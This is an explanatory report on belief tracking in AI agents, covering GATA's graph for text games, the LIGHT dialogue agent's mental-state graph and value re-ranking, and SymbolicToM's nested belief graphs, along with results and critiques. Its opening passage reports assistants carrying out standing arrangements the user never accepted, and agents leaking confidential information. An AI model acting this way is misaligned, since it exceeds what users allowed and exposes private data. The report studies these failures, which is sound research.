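An assistant can also misjudge what it and a single user have agreed on. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that propose a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. The study tested four memory systems, each with four language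 models, and no combination got both cases right in more than 23% of pairs. One of the systems, MemOS, scored 75% on a standard test of keeping facts up to date but 11% here with the same language model. Models given the full history instead scored at most 14%. Reminding the models of the proposal without the user's response made results worse in most set-ups. With one combination, the share of ignored proposals that the assistant carried out anyway rose from 26% to 53%.

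When Chen and colleagues added the missing note of the user's response, one model's score rose from 9% to 34% and another's from 7% to 41%. The note is a small piece of common ground. Only two of the 34 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues surveyed test for anything similar, by checking whether a system tracks who had access to which information.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a record that does affect what an agent says. Three to five language-model agents play colleagues in a workplace, each with some private information it may share and some it must not. They can speak to everyone or send direct messages. In the ToM-Belief condition, each agent keeps a running record of what every other agent knows, doesn't know and wants. With GPT-4o, this cut serious leaks of confidential information from 9.9% to 2.7% and raised a combined score for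 sharing, asking, speed and discretion from 15% to 40%. ToM-Belief gave the highest combined score on five of the six models, but the best result, with GPT-5, was only 62%.

Such a record is less dependable when it exists only as text the model writes while reasoning. *UserHarness* (2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to keep a ledger of what each person has observed and believes. The ledger improved some reasoning steps, but the model still sometimes wrongly assumed that a person knew a prominent fact about the world.

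## GATA: a graph of one agent's own beliefs about a text game

Memory networks mostly store sentences or events. GATA, the graph-aided transformer agent that Adhikari and colleagues built in 2020, stores relations between things in an adjacency tensor and uses them to choose its next action. It plays text games, in which the player reads a description of a place, gives a short command such as "go west", and reads what happens.

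### The cooking games

Adhikari and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text games, to make more than 500 games about cooking. The player has to discover a recipe, collect the ingredients and use a knife, stove or oven to prepare each one as the recipe specifies. Each ingredient found and each correct preparation earns a point. A wrong preparation, such as slicing a carrot that should be diced, ends the game. At every step, the player chooses from a list of possible commands, which has about 28 entries on average in level 4.

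These games are partially observable because the text describes only what the player can currently see. A player who reads the recipe in the kitchen and then walks to the backyard has to remember both the recipe and the way back. People who play text games often draw maps for this reason, as Ammanabrolu and Riedl note in *Modeling Worlds in Text* (2021). Earlier game-playing agents kept a similar map as a graph and filled it in using hand-written rules, whereas GATA learns to fill in its graph from the text.

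The games have five levels. Levels 1 and 2 take place in a single room. Level 3 has nine rooms but no cutting or cooking, level 4 has six rooms and up to three ingredients to prepare, and level 5 mixes the other four. Levels 1 to 4 each have 100 games for training, 20 for choosing the best version of the agent and 20 for the final test. The test games have new recipes and maps, whereas most researchers at the time trained and tested an agent on the same game.

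### Updating the graph

GATA's tensor covers 10 relations and 99 entities, enough for any of the generated games, and its values range from −1 to 1. The entities include conditions such as "closed" and "sliced", so an "is" edge from "carrot" to "sliced" represents a sliced carrot. GATA is given the possible entities and relations but has to learn how they connect.

At each step, a part of GATA called the graph updater converts the previous graph $\mathcal{G}_{t-1}$, the new text $O_t$ and the last action $A_{t-1}$ into vectors and combines them:

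$$\Delta g_t = f_\Delta(\mathcal{G}_{t-1}, O_t, A_{t-1})$$

The function $f_\Delta$ uses attention to match the words of the text and of the action with the entities in the graph, then condenses the result into the graph update, $\Delta g_t$, a vector of 256 numbers. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries a memory from one step to the next, merges this vector into its memory $h_t$ of 64 numbers. Finally, a decoder $f_d$ expands the memory into the full tensor:

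$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1}, \Delta g_t), \qquad \mathcal{G}_t = f_d(h_t)$$

The updater therefore generates a change, $\Delta g_t$, at each step, and the recurrent network combines it with what came before. $\Delta g_t$ is not a list of edges to add or remove. If the player opens a fridge and finds a chicken leg, the decoder recomputes all 98,010 entries in the graph, although most of them should barely change. GATA's lasting memory is mainly the 64 numbers in $h_t$, from which the decoder computes the graph.

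### Training the updater without correct graphs

Adhikari and colleagues trained GATA's updater on recordings from a separate set of cooking games, mostly walkthroughs with some random detours, and tried two training tasks. GATA doesn't train on the true graph, though TextWorld can supply it for any game.

In observation generation, a second network has to reproduce the current text word by word from the graph and the last action. Training minimises

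$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OG}} = -\sum_i \log p(O_t^i \mid O_t^1, \ldots, O_t^{i-1}, \mathcal{G}_t, A_{t-1})$$

where $O_t^i$ is the $i$-th word. The loss is large when the network gives the real words a low probability, so the graph has to contain the information needed to predict them. On new games the reproduced text reached an F1 of 0.68. In one example, the real kitchen had a cookbook on the table and a knife on the counter. The reproduction mentioned both objects but swapped their places, and it left out an onion on the floor.

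The alternative, contrastive observation classification, replaces writing with recognition. A network $\mathcal{D}$ sees the graph together with either the true text or a "corrupted" one, which is a text taken at random from elsewhere in the recordings. It estimates the probability that the text is the true one, and training maximises

$$\log \mathcal{D}(O_t, \mathcal{G}_t) + \log\big(1 - \mathcal{D}(\tilde{O}_t, \mathcal{G}_t)\big)$$

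averaged over the steps of a game, where $\tilde{O}_t$ is the corrupted text. This frees the updater from learning grammar and style, which it would need only for writing. The network was right 97% of the time on new games.

Both tasks test the graph on the current text, which the updater has just read. Neither directly rewards the updater for remembering a room the player has left, though that is the main reason to have a belief graph. Game scores can't teach it to remember either, because Adhikari and colleagues freeze the updater before GATA starts learning to play.

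### From graph to action

The action selector first has to turn the graph into vectors. It uses a relational graph convolutional network, which gives each entity a vector and repeatedly updates it with information from the entity's neighbours. In its basic form, one layer computes

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_r \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i^r} W_r h_j\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i^r$ is the set of neighbours of entity $i$ under relation $r$, each $W$ is a table of learned weights, and $\sigma$ keeps the result within bounds. Because each relation has its own weights, being in a fridge and being west of a fridge have different effects. Suppose a carrot is in a fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. After one layer the carrot's vector contains information about the fridge. After two it also contains information about the kitchen, which the fridge's vector picked up in the first layer. GATA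 uses six layers, and since its graph has a number for every pair of entities, it treats all of them as neighbours.

GATA also adds a vector for the name of each relation, which helps it learn, for example, that "east of" and "west of" are opposites. Adhikari and colleagues tested the encoder on true graphs by giving it the graphs before and after a move. It identified the move 89% of the time with relation names and 47% without them.

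Attention then links the graph to the current text, and a final network scores every command on the game's list. GATA learns these scores by Q-learning. The score $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, which here means the graph and the text. After a move that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, training shifts the score towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

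The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a point earned ten moves from now counts for about a third as much as one earned now. GATA plays 100,000 training games of at most 50 moves each, using several standard refinements of this method.

### Results by difficulty

The main baseline has the same text encoder and scorer as GATA but sees only the current text. A second baseline adds a recurrent memory. Adhikari and colleagues also built two variants of GATA that use true graphs. GATA-GTP learns to update its graph from the true graphs of the separate training set, then infers its own graphs during play. GATA-GTF receives the full true graph at every step of every game, including the test games.

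The table shows the percentage of available points scored in the test games, first after training on 20 games and then after training on 100. GATA and GATA-GTP also receive the current text.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.2 / 62.5 | 26.0 / 32.0 | 16.7 / 38.3 | 18.2 / 17.7 | 27.9 / 34.6 | – |
| Text and recurrent memory | 62.5 / 58.8 | 32.0 / 31.0 | 28.3 / 36.7 | 12.7 / 21.4 | 26.5 / 27.4 | 3.9% |
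| GATA | 68.8 / 62.5 | 33.0 / 33.0 | 41.7 / 46.7 | 17.7 / 25.9 | 27.0 / 33.4 | 24.2% |
| GATA-GTP | 65.0 / 62.5 | 32.0 / 32.0 | 41.7 / 51.7 | 12.3 / 21.8 | 23.5 / 23.5 | 14.9% |
| GATA-GTF | 48.7 / 95.0 | 61.0 / 95.0 | 46.7 / 70.0 | 23.6 / 37.3 | 28.9 / 52.8 | 81.6% |

The 24.2% is the average of GATA's ten relative gains over the text-only agent, and one large gain accounts for more than half of it. On level 3 with 20 training games, GATA scored 150% higher than the text-only agent. The other nine gains average about 10%. Across all ten comparisons, the average score is 34 for the text-only agent and 39 for GATA.

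The figure is also for the best of eight versions of GATA, which differ in the training task, in whether the agent sees the text as well as the graph, and in how the graph encoder is initialized. Their average gains range from 4.8% to 24.2%. All eight beat the text-only agent and the one with recurrent memory, so the graph seems to help, though generally by less than the headline figure. It helped most on level 3, which has many rooms to search and no cooking, and with 100 training games it also helped on level 4, which is roughly where one would expect a memory of places to be useful.

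GATA-GTF shows how much an accurate graph would help. After training on 100 games, it scored 95% on the two single-room levels, where GATA scored 62.5% and 33%. Part of this advantage comes from information that GATA could not have had, because the full graph includes things the player has not yet discovered.

### Readable graphs and robust ones

GATA-GTP learned from true graphs, yet it did worse than GATA, which never saw one. Without the current text to help it, its average gain disappeared altogether (−1.2%, against 20.2% for GATA). Adhikari and colleagues attribute this to the form of its graph. GATA-GTP keeps a discrete graph, in which an edge either exists or doesn't, and updates it by writing commands. When the player walks from a backyard into a shed and sees a closed toolbox, the commands include:

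- add: player –at→ shed
- add: toolbox –in→ shed
- add: toolbox –is→ closed
- delete: player –at→ backyard

Anyone can read and check these commands. But if the updater omits the last one, the graph places the player in two locations at once, and the next update starts from that mistaken graph, so errors can accumulate over a game. In GATA's continuous graph, a mistake may only make an entry slightly too high or too low, and the recurrent network can learn to correct it gradually. This explanation is plausible, but the two agents' updaters were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness.

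GATA's continuous graph is hard to read. Nearly all of its entries are nonzero, whereas a true graph is mostly zeros, and training doesn't force the entry for "carrot is sliced" to be high when the carrot is sliced. Some entries may instead reflect the grammar of the descriptions. Adhikari and colleagues concede that the graphs are technically recurrent hidden states, tied only weakly to the names of entities and relations.

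To test what the graphs contain, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to recover the relations between two entities from GATA's entries for that pair. For pairs that were related according to everything the player had seen so far, the probe got the relations exactly right 70% of the time after training on observation generation and 65% after training on the contrastive task. Its accuracy was 97% with true graphs and 61% with the hidden state of a text-only recurrent network trained in the same way. GATA's graph therefore contains facts about the game, but a linear probe can recover only somewhat more of them from it than from an ordinary recurrent memory.

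### Belief states in words

Language models now play the cooking games almost perfectly using only the transcript of the game so far, without a belief graph. In the current results for *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of text games for testing language models, the ten best models overall each score at least 98.7% on the cooking games. Researchers still give such agents explicit belief states for long tasks, where the transcript grows and old facts get mixed up with current ones. These belief states are usually written in words, which makes them readable, and several designs try to regain some of the robustness of GATA's numerical graph.

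One way is to grade each belief, as *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does. It trains one language model to keep a list of claims about the world, each labelled from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another to choose actions based on that list. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, it won 79.3% of games across three types of TextWorld game, compared with 74.0% for the best rival. On the cooking games, however, it won 69.0% and the same rival won 75.5%. *PABU* (2026) uses a single model both to update a compact written belief state and to choose actions. It won only 32.5% of the cooking games in Singh and colleagues' tests, where PABU and Agent-BRACE had both trained on a different type of game.

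Another way is to check each update before accepting it. The agent in *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records entities, their states and their relations, along with what it still needs to find out or do. A separate check looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and the agent revises its record if necessary. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent succeeded on 88.8% of household tasks described in text, compared with 73.9% without the check. This fits the idea that errors accumulate in discrete records.

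Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, calculate the agent's beliefs by Bayes' rule instead of having the language model keep track of them. They test this on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent can listen before opening a door, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. Hearing the tiger on the left raises the probability of "left" from 50% to 85%, and hearing it there again raises it to 97%. Given only these probabilities, GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it kept notes on its beliefs in its own words, it opened the safe door in 32, the same as with no record. The calculation requires knowing in advance how reliable each observation is, which is easy in a puzzle with two doors but much harder in a text game.

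### Whose beliefs?

GATA uses the graph of its own beliefs to choose actions, as the fourth condition requires a tracker to do with someone else's beliefs. It fails the first condition because it keeps no record of anyone else's beliefs. Its one tensor depends only on what the player has read and done, and the cooking games have no other character whose beliefs could differ from the player's.

GATA's graph would still represent only the player's beliefs if the game had another character. Suppose Bob sees a knife on the counter and leaves, and the player then moves the knife to the table. The graph could include Bob, the room he is in and the knife's new location. But the entry for "knife on counter" represents the player's belief, which is now that the knife isn't there, and the tensor has no separate entry for Bob's belief that it is still there.

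Like the robot that still has "celery in basket" in its memory, GATA can have false beliefs but can't recognise them as false. The 2026 agents can revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it, but they too record only their own beliefs. Qiu and colleagues' dialogue agent uses a similar graph in a game with other characters to talk to.

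## The LIGHT agent: a mental-state graph updated by actions and dialogue

GATA plays alone, but Qiu and colleagues' agent plays a character who shares a room with another character and talks to them. The agent, presented in a 2021 preprint and at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL in 2022, keeps a graph much like GATA's, which the paper calls the agent's "mental state", and uses it to choose what to say and do. The graph records only the agent's own beliefs, though such a graph could also record the other character's. The agent updates it from both actions and speech, as a tracker of other people's beliefs would also need to do.

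### LIGHT, a fantasy game with conversation

LIGHT is a text game that Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*. Crowdworkers wrote almost everything in it, including 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters. Each character has a persona, usually three to five sentences in the first person. A servant, for example, comes from the lower class, can't read and obeys orders without question.

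Other crowdworkers then played the characters in pairs, producing 10,777 conversations. On each turn, a player writes an utterance and can also either take a physical action, such as giving or stealing an object, or use an "emote". The 22 emotes are gestures, such as winking or frowning, that show a feeling without changing anything else in the game.

In one conversation, a king hands the servant his scepter and tells him to polish it. The servant puts the scepter in a small bucket. The king also hands over his crown because its jewels seem loose, and the servant protests that he isn't qualified to check them. Then a bearskin rug startles the servant and he drops the crown.

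To test a model, researchers hide a player's next utterance, emote or action and have the model pick it from a list. For an utterance, the list contains the real one and 19 random ones. For an emote, it contains all 22 emotes. For an action, Urbanek and colleagues list only the actions possible at that moment, and a random choice is right about 12% of the time. The "seen" test has 1,000 conversations set in locations from the training data. The "unseen" test has 739 conversations set in kinds of places absent from the training data, such as frozen tundra and cities in the clouds.

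A model therefore scores well by predicting what a human player did in the role. A sensible reply that differs from the player's counts as wrong, which is partly why even people guess the right emote only about 30% of the time.

The strongest models in the original LIGHT paper used BERT, a 2018 language model that turns text into vectors. The Bi-Ranker encodes the situation and each candidate separately, then compares the vectors. The Cross-Ranker encodes the situation and a candidate together, so how it represents each can depend on the other. It is better at choosing actions but much slower. Picking an utterance from all 110,877 in the training data takes the Bi-Ranker about two seconds and the Cross-Ranker almost seven hours.

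### The initial graph

Qiu and colleagues' agent starts from a text description of the setting. In their example, a priest is in an old crypt with a graveyard keeper. The text describes the crypt and the objects in it, including a rusty gate, a broken cross and a bible, and gives the priest's persona: he helps the needy, the town respects him, and he can't accept lying. A parser built from hand-written rules and standard language tools turns the text into a graph. The nodes are the two characters, the objects, the persona and the descriptions, and the edges show relations such as what a character is carrying.

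The text includes the priest's persona but identifies the agent's partner only as the graveyard keeper who lives across the yard. Each human player likewise knew only their own character's persona.

The graph then changes after every turn. LIGHT's actions follow fixed templates, so simple rules can convert them into exact changes to the graph. Speech is free-form, and Qiu and colleagues considered it too hard to convert with rules, so they built a hybrid. It updates the graph with commands after an action, as GATA-GTP does, and with a recurrent network after an utterance, as GATA does.

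### Giving the scepter to the servant

The rules use two operations. ADD(source, destination, relation) creates an edge, and DEL(source, destination, relation) removes one. When the king performs "give scepter to servant", the parser produces:

- DEL(king, scepter, carrying)
- ADD(servant, scepter, carrying)

In the adjacency tensor, the "carrying" entry from king to scepter drops from 1 to 0, and the one from servant to scepter rises from 0 to 1. Nothing else changes. The paper works out only this type of action, but LIGHT's own rules suggest how the others would go. They treat a container as carrying what is inside it, so when the servant puts the scepter in the bucket, the operations would be:

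- DEL(servant, scepter, carrying)
- ADD(small bucket, scepter, carrying)

LIGHT's program stores the state of the game in much the same way. Objects and characters are nodes, edges describe where things are, and each action has conditions and an outcome. For example, a character can give away an object only if they are holding it and the recipient is in the same room, and the recipient then carries it. The rule-based part of the "mental state" is therefore close to a copy of the game's records. This works because both characters stay in one room and see everything that happens there.

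It also means that the rules capture little of what people normally call a mental state. If the king hits the servant, LIGHT notifies the servant, but no object moves and no edge has to change, even though the servant's opinion of the king has presumably changed a good deal.

### Learning from what people say

After an utterance, the recurrent network updates the graph as GATA's does, with BERT encoding the text. This could in principle capture things that no rule covers. When the king says that the jewels in his crown seem loose, the network can adjust some of the numbers in the graph, but there is no edge labelled "loose", and it would be hard to tell from the graph what the agent had understood.

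ADD and DEL change single entries, but the recurrent network recalculates the whole graph, so the two kinds of update can conflict. The network takes the previous graph as input, so an edge that a rule has just created can influence the next graph, but it may not survive unchanged. In the paper's picture of the servant's graph at one point in a conversation, the "carrying" edge from servant to crown is very weak, whereas rules alone would have made it either present or absent.

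### Scoring the candidates

To choose its next move, the agent encodes the graph with a relational graph convolutional network, as GATA does, and the conversation with BERT. Attention in both directions between the two encodings lets the agent focus on the parts of the graph mentioned in the conversation. A final network scores each candidate move.

The agent then applies an action mask, which removes candidate actions that are impossible according to the graph. Because the "carrying" edge from servant to crown is very weak, the mask removes any action in which the servant gives the crown to someone. Urbanek and colleagues had used the game's information about objects to remove impossible actions in advance, whereas Qiu and colleagues leave them in and let the agent work out what is possible. A mistake in the graph can therefore make the mask remove the right answer.

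### Re-ranking by human values

A model of human values then reorders the three best remaining candidates by how well they suit the character. The model is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere recognise ten basic values but rank them differently: achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.

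The training data come from *ValueNet*, a companion paper by Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021). They searched a collection of everyday social situations for words related to each value and asked crowdworkers about the results. One question was whether someone who values benevolence would say "today I buried and mourned a rat". "Yes" counts as +1, "no" as −1 and "unrelated" as 0. Four workers judged each situation, and the dataset contains the 21,374 on which at least three agreed.

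These judgements are hard to predict. A BERT model trained on them predicted the correct label out of three 61% of the time, compared with 58% for a much simpler word-based classifier. It identified only 39% of the situations that workers had labelled +1. The LIGHT agent uses the same type of model for its value model, so its scores are rough.

For each value $v$, the model gives a score $f_v$ between −1 and 1 to the character's persona $p$ and to each candidate $a_i$. The agent then compares the two sets of scores:

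$$u(a_i) = \sqrt{\sum_{v} \big(f_v(p) - f_v(a_i)\big)^2}$$

The paper calls $u$ the candidate's "utility" and describes the agent as maximising it, but the formula is a distance, so a smaller value means a better match. An agent that maximised it would choose the most out-of-character candidate. Since the value model improves the results, the program presumably picks the smallest distance.

As an example with made-up scores for two of the ten values, suppose the servant's persona scores 0.8 on conformity and −0.4 on stimulation. "Yes, my lord" scores 0.7 and −0.3, so its distance from the persona is 0.14. "Fetch it yourself" scores −0.6 and 0.4, which gives a distance of 1.61. The servant says "Yes, my lord" because it is closer to the persona.

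Even with the correct sign, a distance isn't quite right as a utility. If a character's persona scores 0.3 on security, the formula ranks an action that scores 0.3 above one that scores 0.9, but someone who cares mildly about safety would normally still prefer the safer option, all else being equal. The formula measures whether a line sounds like the character, which suits a test based on role-play.

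### Results

The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the seen test, then on the unseen test. The memory network comes from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and Urbanek and colleagues adapted it to LIGHT.

| Method | Utterance | Action | Emote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.0 / 5.0 | 12.2 / 12.1 | 4.5 / 4.5 |
| Memory network | 70.9 / 66.0 | 24.5 / 21.1 | 17.3 / 16.6 |
| BERT Bi-Ranker | 76.5 / 70.5 | 42.5 / 38.8 | 25.0 / 25.7 |
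| BERT Cross-Ranker | 74.9 / 69.7 | 50.7 / 51.8 | 25.8 / 28.6 |
| Discrete graph | 75.8 / 69.9 | 52.1 / 53.4 | 25.1 / 25.5 |
| Continuous graph | 77.3 / 72.1 | 49.3 / 45.2 | 26.2 / 29.1 |
| Hybrid graph | 78.4 / 72.3 | 53.5 / 54.3 | 26.1 / 29.5 |
| Hybrid graph and mask | 78.5 / 72.3 | 54.5 / 55.4 | 26.1 / 29.4 |
| Hybrid graph, mask and values | 78.8 / 72.6 | 56.4 / 57.5 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
| Humans | 87.5 / 91.8 | 62.0 / 71.9 | 27.0 / 34.4 |

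The full system helps most with actions. On unseen settings, it chose the right action 57.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the Cross-Ranker. Of this 5.7-point gain, 2.5 points came with the hybrid graph, 1.1 with the mask and 2.1 with the value model. The pattern on seen settings is almost the same.

Comparing the three kinds of graph shows why Qiu and colleagues combined two methods. The discrete graph, which only actions can change, beat both BERT models at choosing actions but was slightly worse than the Bi-Ranker at choosing utterances. The continuous graph did better than the discrete one on utterances and emotes, but was 8.2 points worse at choosing actions in unseen settings. It probably learned too little about actions, which are much rarer in LIGHT than utterances. The hybrid, which combines the two, was the best of the three on every measure except emotes in seen settings,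 where it trailed the continuous graph by 0.1 points.

The mask filters out impossible actions. As expected, it raises action accuracy by about a point and makes practically no difference elsewhere. This small gain suggests that the scorer had already learned to avoid most impossible actions.

The gains on dialogue are small. The full system is 2.3 points better than the Bi-Ranker on seen settings and 2.1 points better on unseen ones, where people score another 19 points higher. The value model contributes only 0.3 points, although it is meant to keep the agent in character, which shows mostly in what the agent says. Persona text itself makes a larger difference. When Urbanek and colleagues gave the Bi-Ranker the persona as well as the conversation, its accuracy on utterances in their validation data rose from 68.1% to 73.3%. The persona is already in the graph, so the agent has taken it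 into account before the value model reorders the last three candidates.

The results for emotes are weaker still. The seen test contains 2,495 emotes, so a lead of 0.3 points over the Cross-Ranker is only seven or eight emotes. The paper gives a single figure for each method, without repeated training runs, so differences this small could easily be chance.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over BERT comes from the graph. The BERT scores are from the original LIGHT paper, where the models didn't receive a description of what each character was carrying. Qiu and colleagues' graph includes this information, which helps predict who will give what to whom. On the other hand, the BERT models chose from an easier list of actions, with the impossible ones already removed. The new agent also has a different scorer, and no version of it was tested without a graph. Such a test would have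 shown whether the agent needs a graph or just the information in it.

The human scores are also imprecise because they come from small samples. The action scores use 165 turns in seen settings and 114 in unseen ones, which gives a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. The agent is clearly worse than people at choosing actions in unseen settings (57.5% against 71.9%), but in seen settings the difference (56.4% against 62.0%) is within the margin.

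### Whose mental state?

Qiu and colleagues write that their graph tracks the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and about other agents. The beliefs about other agents are mostly about their physical state. For example, "King –carrying→ crown" represents the agent's belief that the king is carrying a crown, but it doesn't attribute any belief to the king.

In this report's terms, the agent's beliefs are zeroth-order. Qiu and colleagues write that the graph can be extended to theory of mind, and they leave deeper levels to future work. Sclar and colleagues disagree about the extension, citing the paper as an approach that cannot model second-order beliefs.

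The agent fails the first of the four conditions for first-order tracking because it has no separate record for its partner. Running two copies, one as the king and one as the servant, would produce two graphs, but each copy would use only its own and have no estimate of what the other's contained.

Because the agent keeps no separate record for its partner, it also can't limit that record to what the partner could have learned. Every event the agent observes changes the same graph, so once Bob moved the celery, the graph would no longer show where Alice last saw it.

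The graph also has no way to represent the partner's false beliefs. If the graph is wrong, the false belief is the agent's own, as with GATA. None of the experiments test false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues argue in the introduction that tracking mental states would help an agent understand irony and implied meanings, but their experiments don't test these separately. They say they plan to build a dataset for implied meanings.

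Like GATA, the agent uses its graph to choose what to do. The mask is the clearest example, because one can identify the edge that ruled out an action.

The agent handles desires separately from beliefs, and they too belong to its own character. They come from the persona text and from the value model, which the agent applies to its own persona and possible replies. The agent could easily apply the same model to its partner's utterances. The ValueNet paper describes a chatbot that invites Jerry for a beer, hears that beer is bad for their fitness, and then recommends healthier things. That chatbot would be attributing a value, but not a belief, to its partner.

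An agent can adapt to its partner without a mental-state graph. Urbanek and colleagues asked the Bi-Ranker, which keeps no graph, how a character would respond to "Can I have some drink?" Based on the partner's name alone, it chose to give wine to a servant and water to a bear.

In LIGHT, an agent has little need to track what its partner believes about objects. Each conversation takes place in one room with both characters present throughout, so both see every action. A second graph for the partner's beliefs about who is carrying what would duplicate the first. Sclar and colleagues similarly think that in text games with several characters, mental states matter mainly for working out intentions and keeping each character's style consistent.

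But characters in LIGHT differ in what they know. Later in the conversation about the scepter, the king boasts that he killed the bear on the floor because it had been stealing children, and adds that the servant has surely heard about it. The servant replies that he hasn't been outside the walls for a long time. The king had a false belief about what the servant knew, and the reply corrected it. Qiu and colleagues' graph cannot represent the servant's ignorance or the king's mistake, because its nodes are the characters, objects and their descriptions. LIGHT also stores both players' personas, although each player sees only one. Researchers could have tested whether the agent could work out what someone else wants by asking it to guess its partner's persona from the conversation and checking the answer.

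## SymbolicToM: a separate graph for each character's beliefs

The LIGHT agent keeps a graph for only one believer. SymbolicToM, which Sclar and colleagues presented in 2023, keeps a graph for each character in a story, and further graphs for what the characters think about each other's beliefs. It answers questions about the story rather than playing or conversing. It needs no training of its own, because it uses the graphs only to select sentences from the story, and an ordinary language model answers the question from them.

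To predict where Alice will look for the celery, SymbolicToM gives the language model only the part of the story that Alice witnessed and the question "Where is the celery?" This turns a first-order question into a zeroth-order one, which the better language models of 2023 could usually answer.

### One graph for each chain of believers

The paper writes $B_{p_1,\ldots,p_k}$ for what $p_1$ thinks that $p_2$ thinks, and so on down to $p_k$, about the current state of the world. $B_{\text{Bob}}$ holds Bob's beliefs, and $B_{\text{Bob,Alice}}$ holds what Bob thinks Alice believes. The user chooses a maximum depth $m$, and SymbolicToM fills up shorter chains by repeating the last name. What Alice thinks that Alice thinks is simply what Alice thinks, so at depth two her own beliefs are $B_{\text{Alice,Alice}}$. Two characters at depth two therefore have four graphs:

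- $B_{\text{Alice,Alice}}$: what Alice believes
- $B_{\text{Alice,Bob}}$: what Alice thinks Bob believes
- $B_{\text{Bob,Alice}}$: what Bob thinks Alice believes
- $B_{\text{Bob,Bob}}$: what Bob believes

A fifth, global graph $G$ represents the true state of the world. All the graphs have the same form. Each edge stores a relation and the story sentence it came from, which the system uses later to pick sentences for the language model.

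### Reading one sentence

SymbolicToM goes through the story a sentence at a time and updates the global graph first. For "Bob then moves the celery to the box", it takes four steps.

1. It looks for edges that the sentence contradicts. A model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, compares the sentence with every edge in $G$. It flags celery –in→ basket, which stays in the graph for now.

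2. It works out the resulting state. Moving celery is an event, and the graph holds only states that last. The system therefore asks GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to complete a sentence that ends "The resulting state after this action is that". GPT-3 supplies "the celery is in the box". A standard extraction tool then converts this into a triple of two entities and a relation, which becomes the edge celery –in→ box.

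3. It finds the witnesses. Starting from the new edge, it follows edges in either direction as far as they go. The nodes it can reach make up a connected component of the graph, and every character among them counts as a witness.

4. It deletes the edges flagged in the first step. Deletion comes last so that the system finds all the witnesses before any of them lose their edges.

The system then updates the characters' graphs in much the same way, but only those whose chain consists entirely of witnesses. If $W$ is the set of witnesses, it updates $B_{p_1,\ldots,p_m}$ for every chain $(p_1,\ldots,p_m)$ in $W^m$.

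The updates also account for things a character would see but the story doesn't list, such as what is in a kitchen they walk into. SymbolicToM assumes that a character knows everything in their own connected component of $G$, so it copies all of those edges into the graphs it is updating. According to the paper, it also removes edges missing from that component, since they represent outdated beliefs. It presumably removes only those that conflict with what the character now sees. Removing every missing edge would make Alice forget the celery as soon as she entered another room, yet the program correctly answers questions about a first room after the characters have gone to a second one.

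### The celery story

The table splits the story's second sentence into its two events.

| Event | Witnesses | Graphs updated | Celery in the global graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob are in a room with a basket and a box | Alice, Bob | all four | – |
| Alice puts the celery in the basket | Alice, Bob | all four | basket |
| Alice leaves the room | Alice, Bob | all four | basket |
| Bob moves the celery to the box | Bob | $B_{\text{Bob,Bob}}$ | box |

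Alice's departure removes the edge Alice –in→ room and adds none, because SymbolicToM stores only positive relations and "Alice is no longer in the room" is a negative one. When Bob then moves the celery, a new edge connects it to the box, which is connected through the room to Bob but not to Alice. Bob is therefore the only witness, and the only chain made up entirely of witnesses is (Bob, Bob), so only Bob's own graph changes. The other three graphs correctly still have the celery in the basket.

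To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the system extracts the names in order, retrieves $B_{\text{Bob,Alice}}$ and shortens the question to "Where is the celery?" It collects the sentences attached to that graph's edges, keeping their original order and wording. An optional filter then keeps only edges that involve something mentioned in the question. The language model receives the sentence saying that Alice put the celery in the basket, but not the one about the box. ChatGPT got this question wrong when given the whole story.

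Like the multiple-observer network, SymbolicToM filters the story for each character, but it uses the story to work out who witnessed each event instead of needing a table of witnesses. This meets the second condition for first-order tracking. Unlike a snapshot in Textual Time Travel, Alice's graph can also combine things she saw at different times.

### How many graphs?

Each of the $m$ places in a chain can hold any of the $n$ characters, so the system needs $n^m$ graphs. An event with $w$ witnesses updates $w^m$ of them.

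Suppose Carol is in the room as well. Alice leaves, Bob moves the celery to the box while Carol watches, Bob leaves too, and Carol moves the celery to a drawer. There are now $3^2 = 9$ graphs. Bob's move changes four of them and Carol's changes one. The celery ends up in these places:

| | Alice believes | Bob believes | Carol believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice thinks that | basket | basket | basket |
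| Bob thinks that | basket | box | box |
| Carol thinks that | basket | box | drawer |

The diagonal gives each person's own belief. Five characters need 25 graphs at depth two, 125 at depth three and 625 at depth four. Sclar and colleagues used depth two in all their experiments. They point out that people also find deep nesting hard, and that psychologists' third-order tests are meant for teenagers and adults. They suggest that if memory is limited, the system could read the questions first and build only the graphs it needs.

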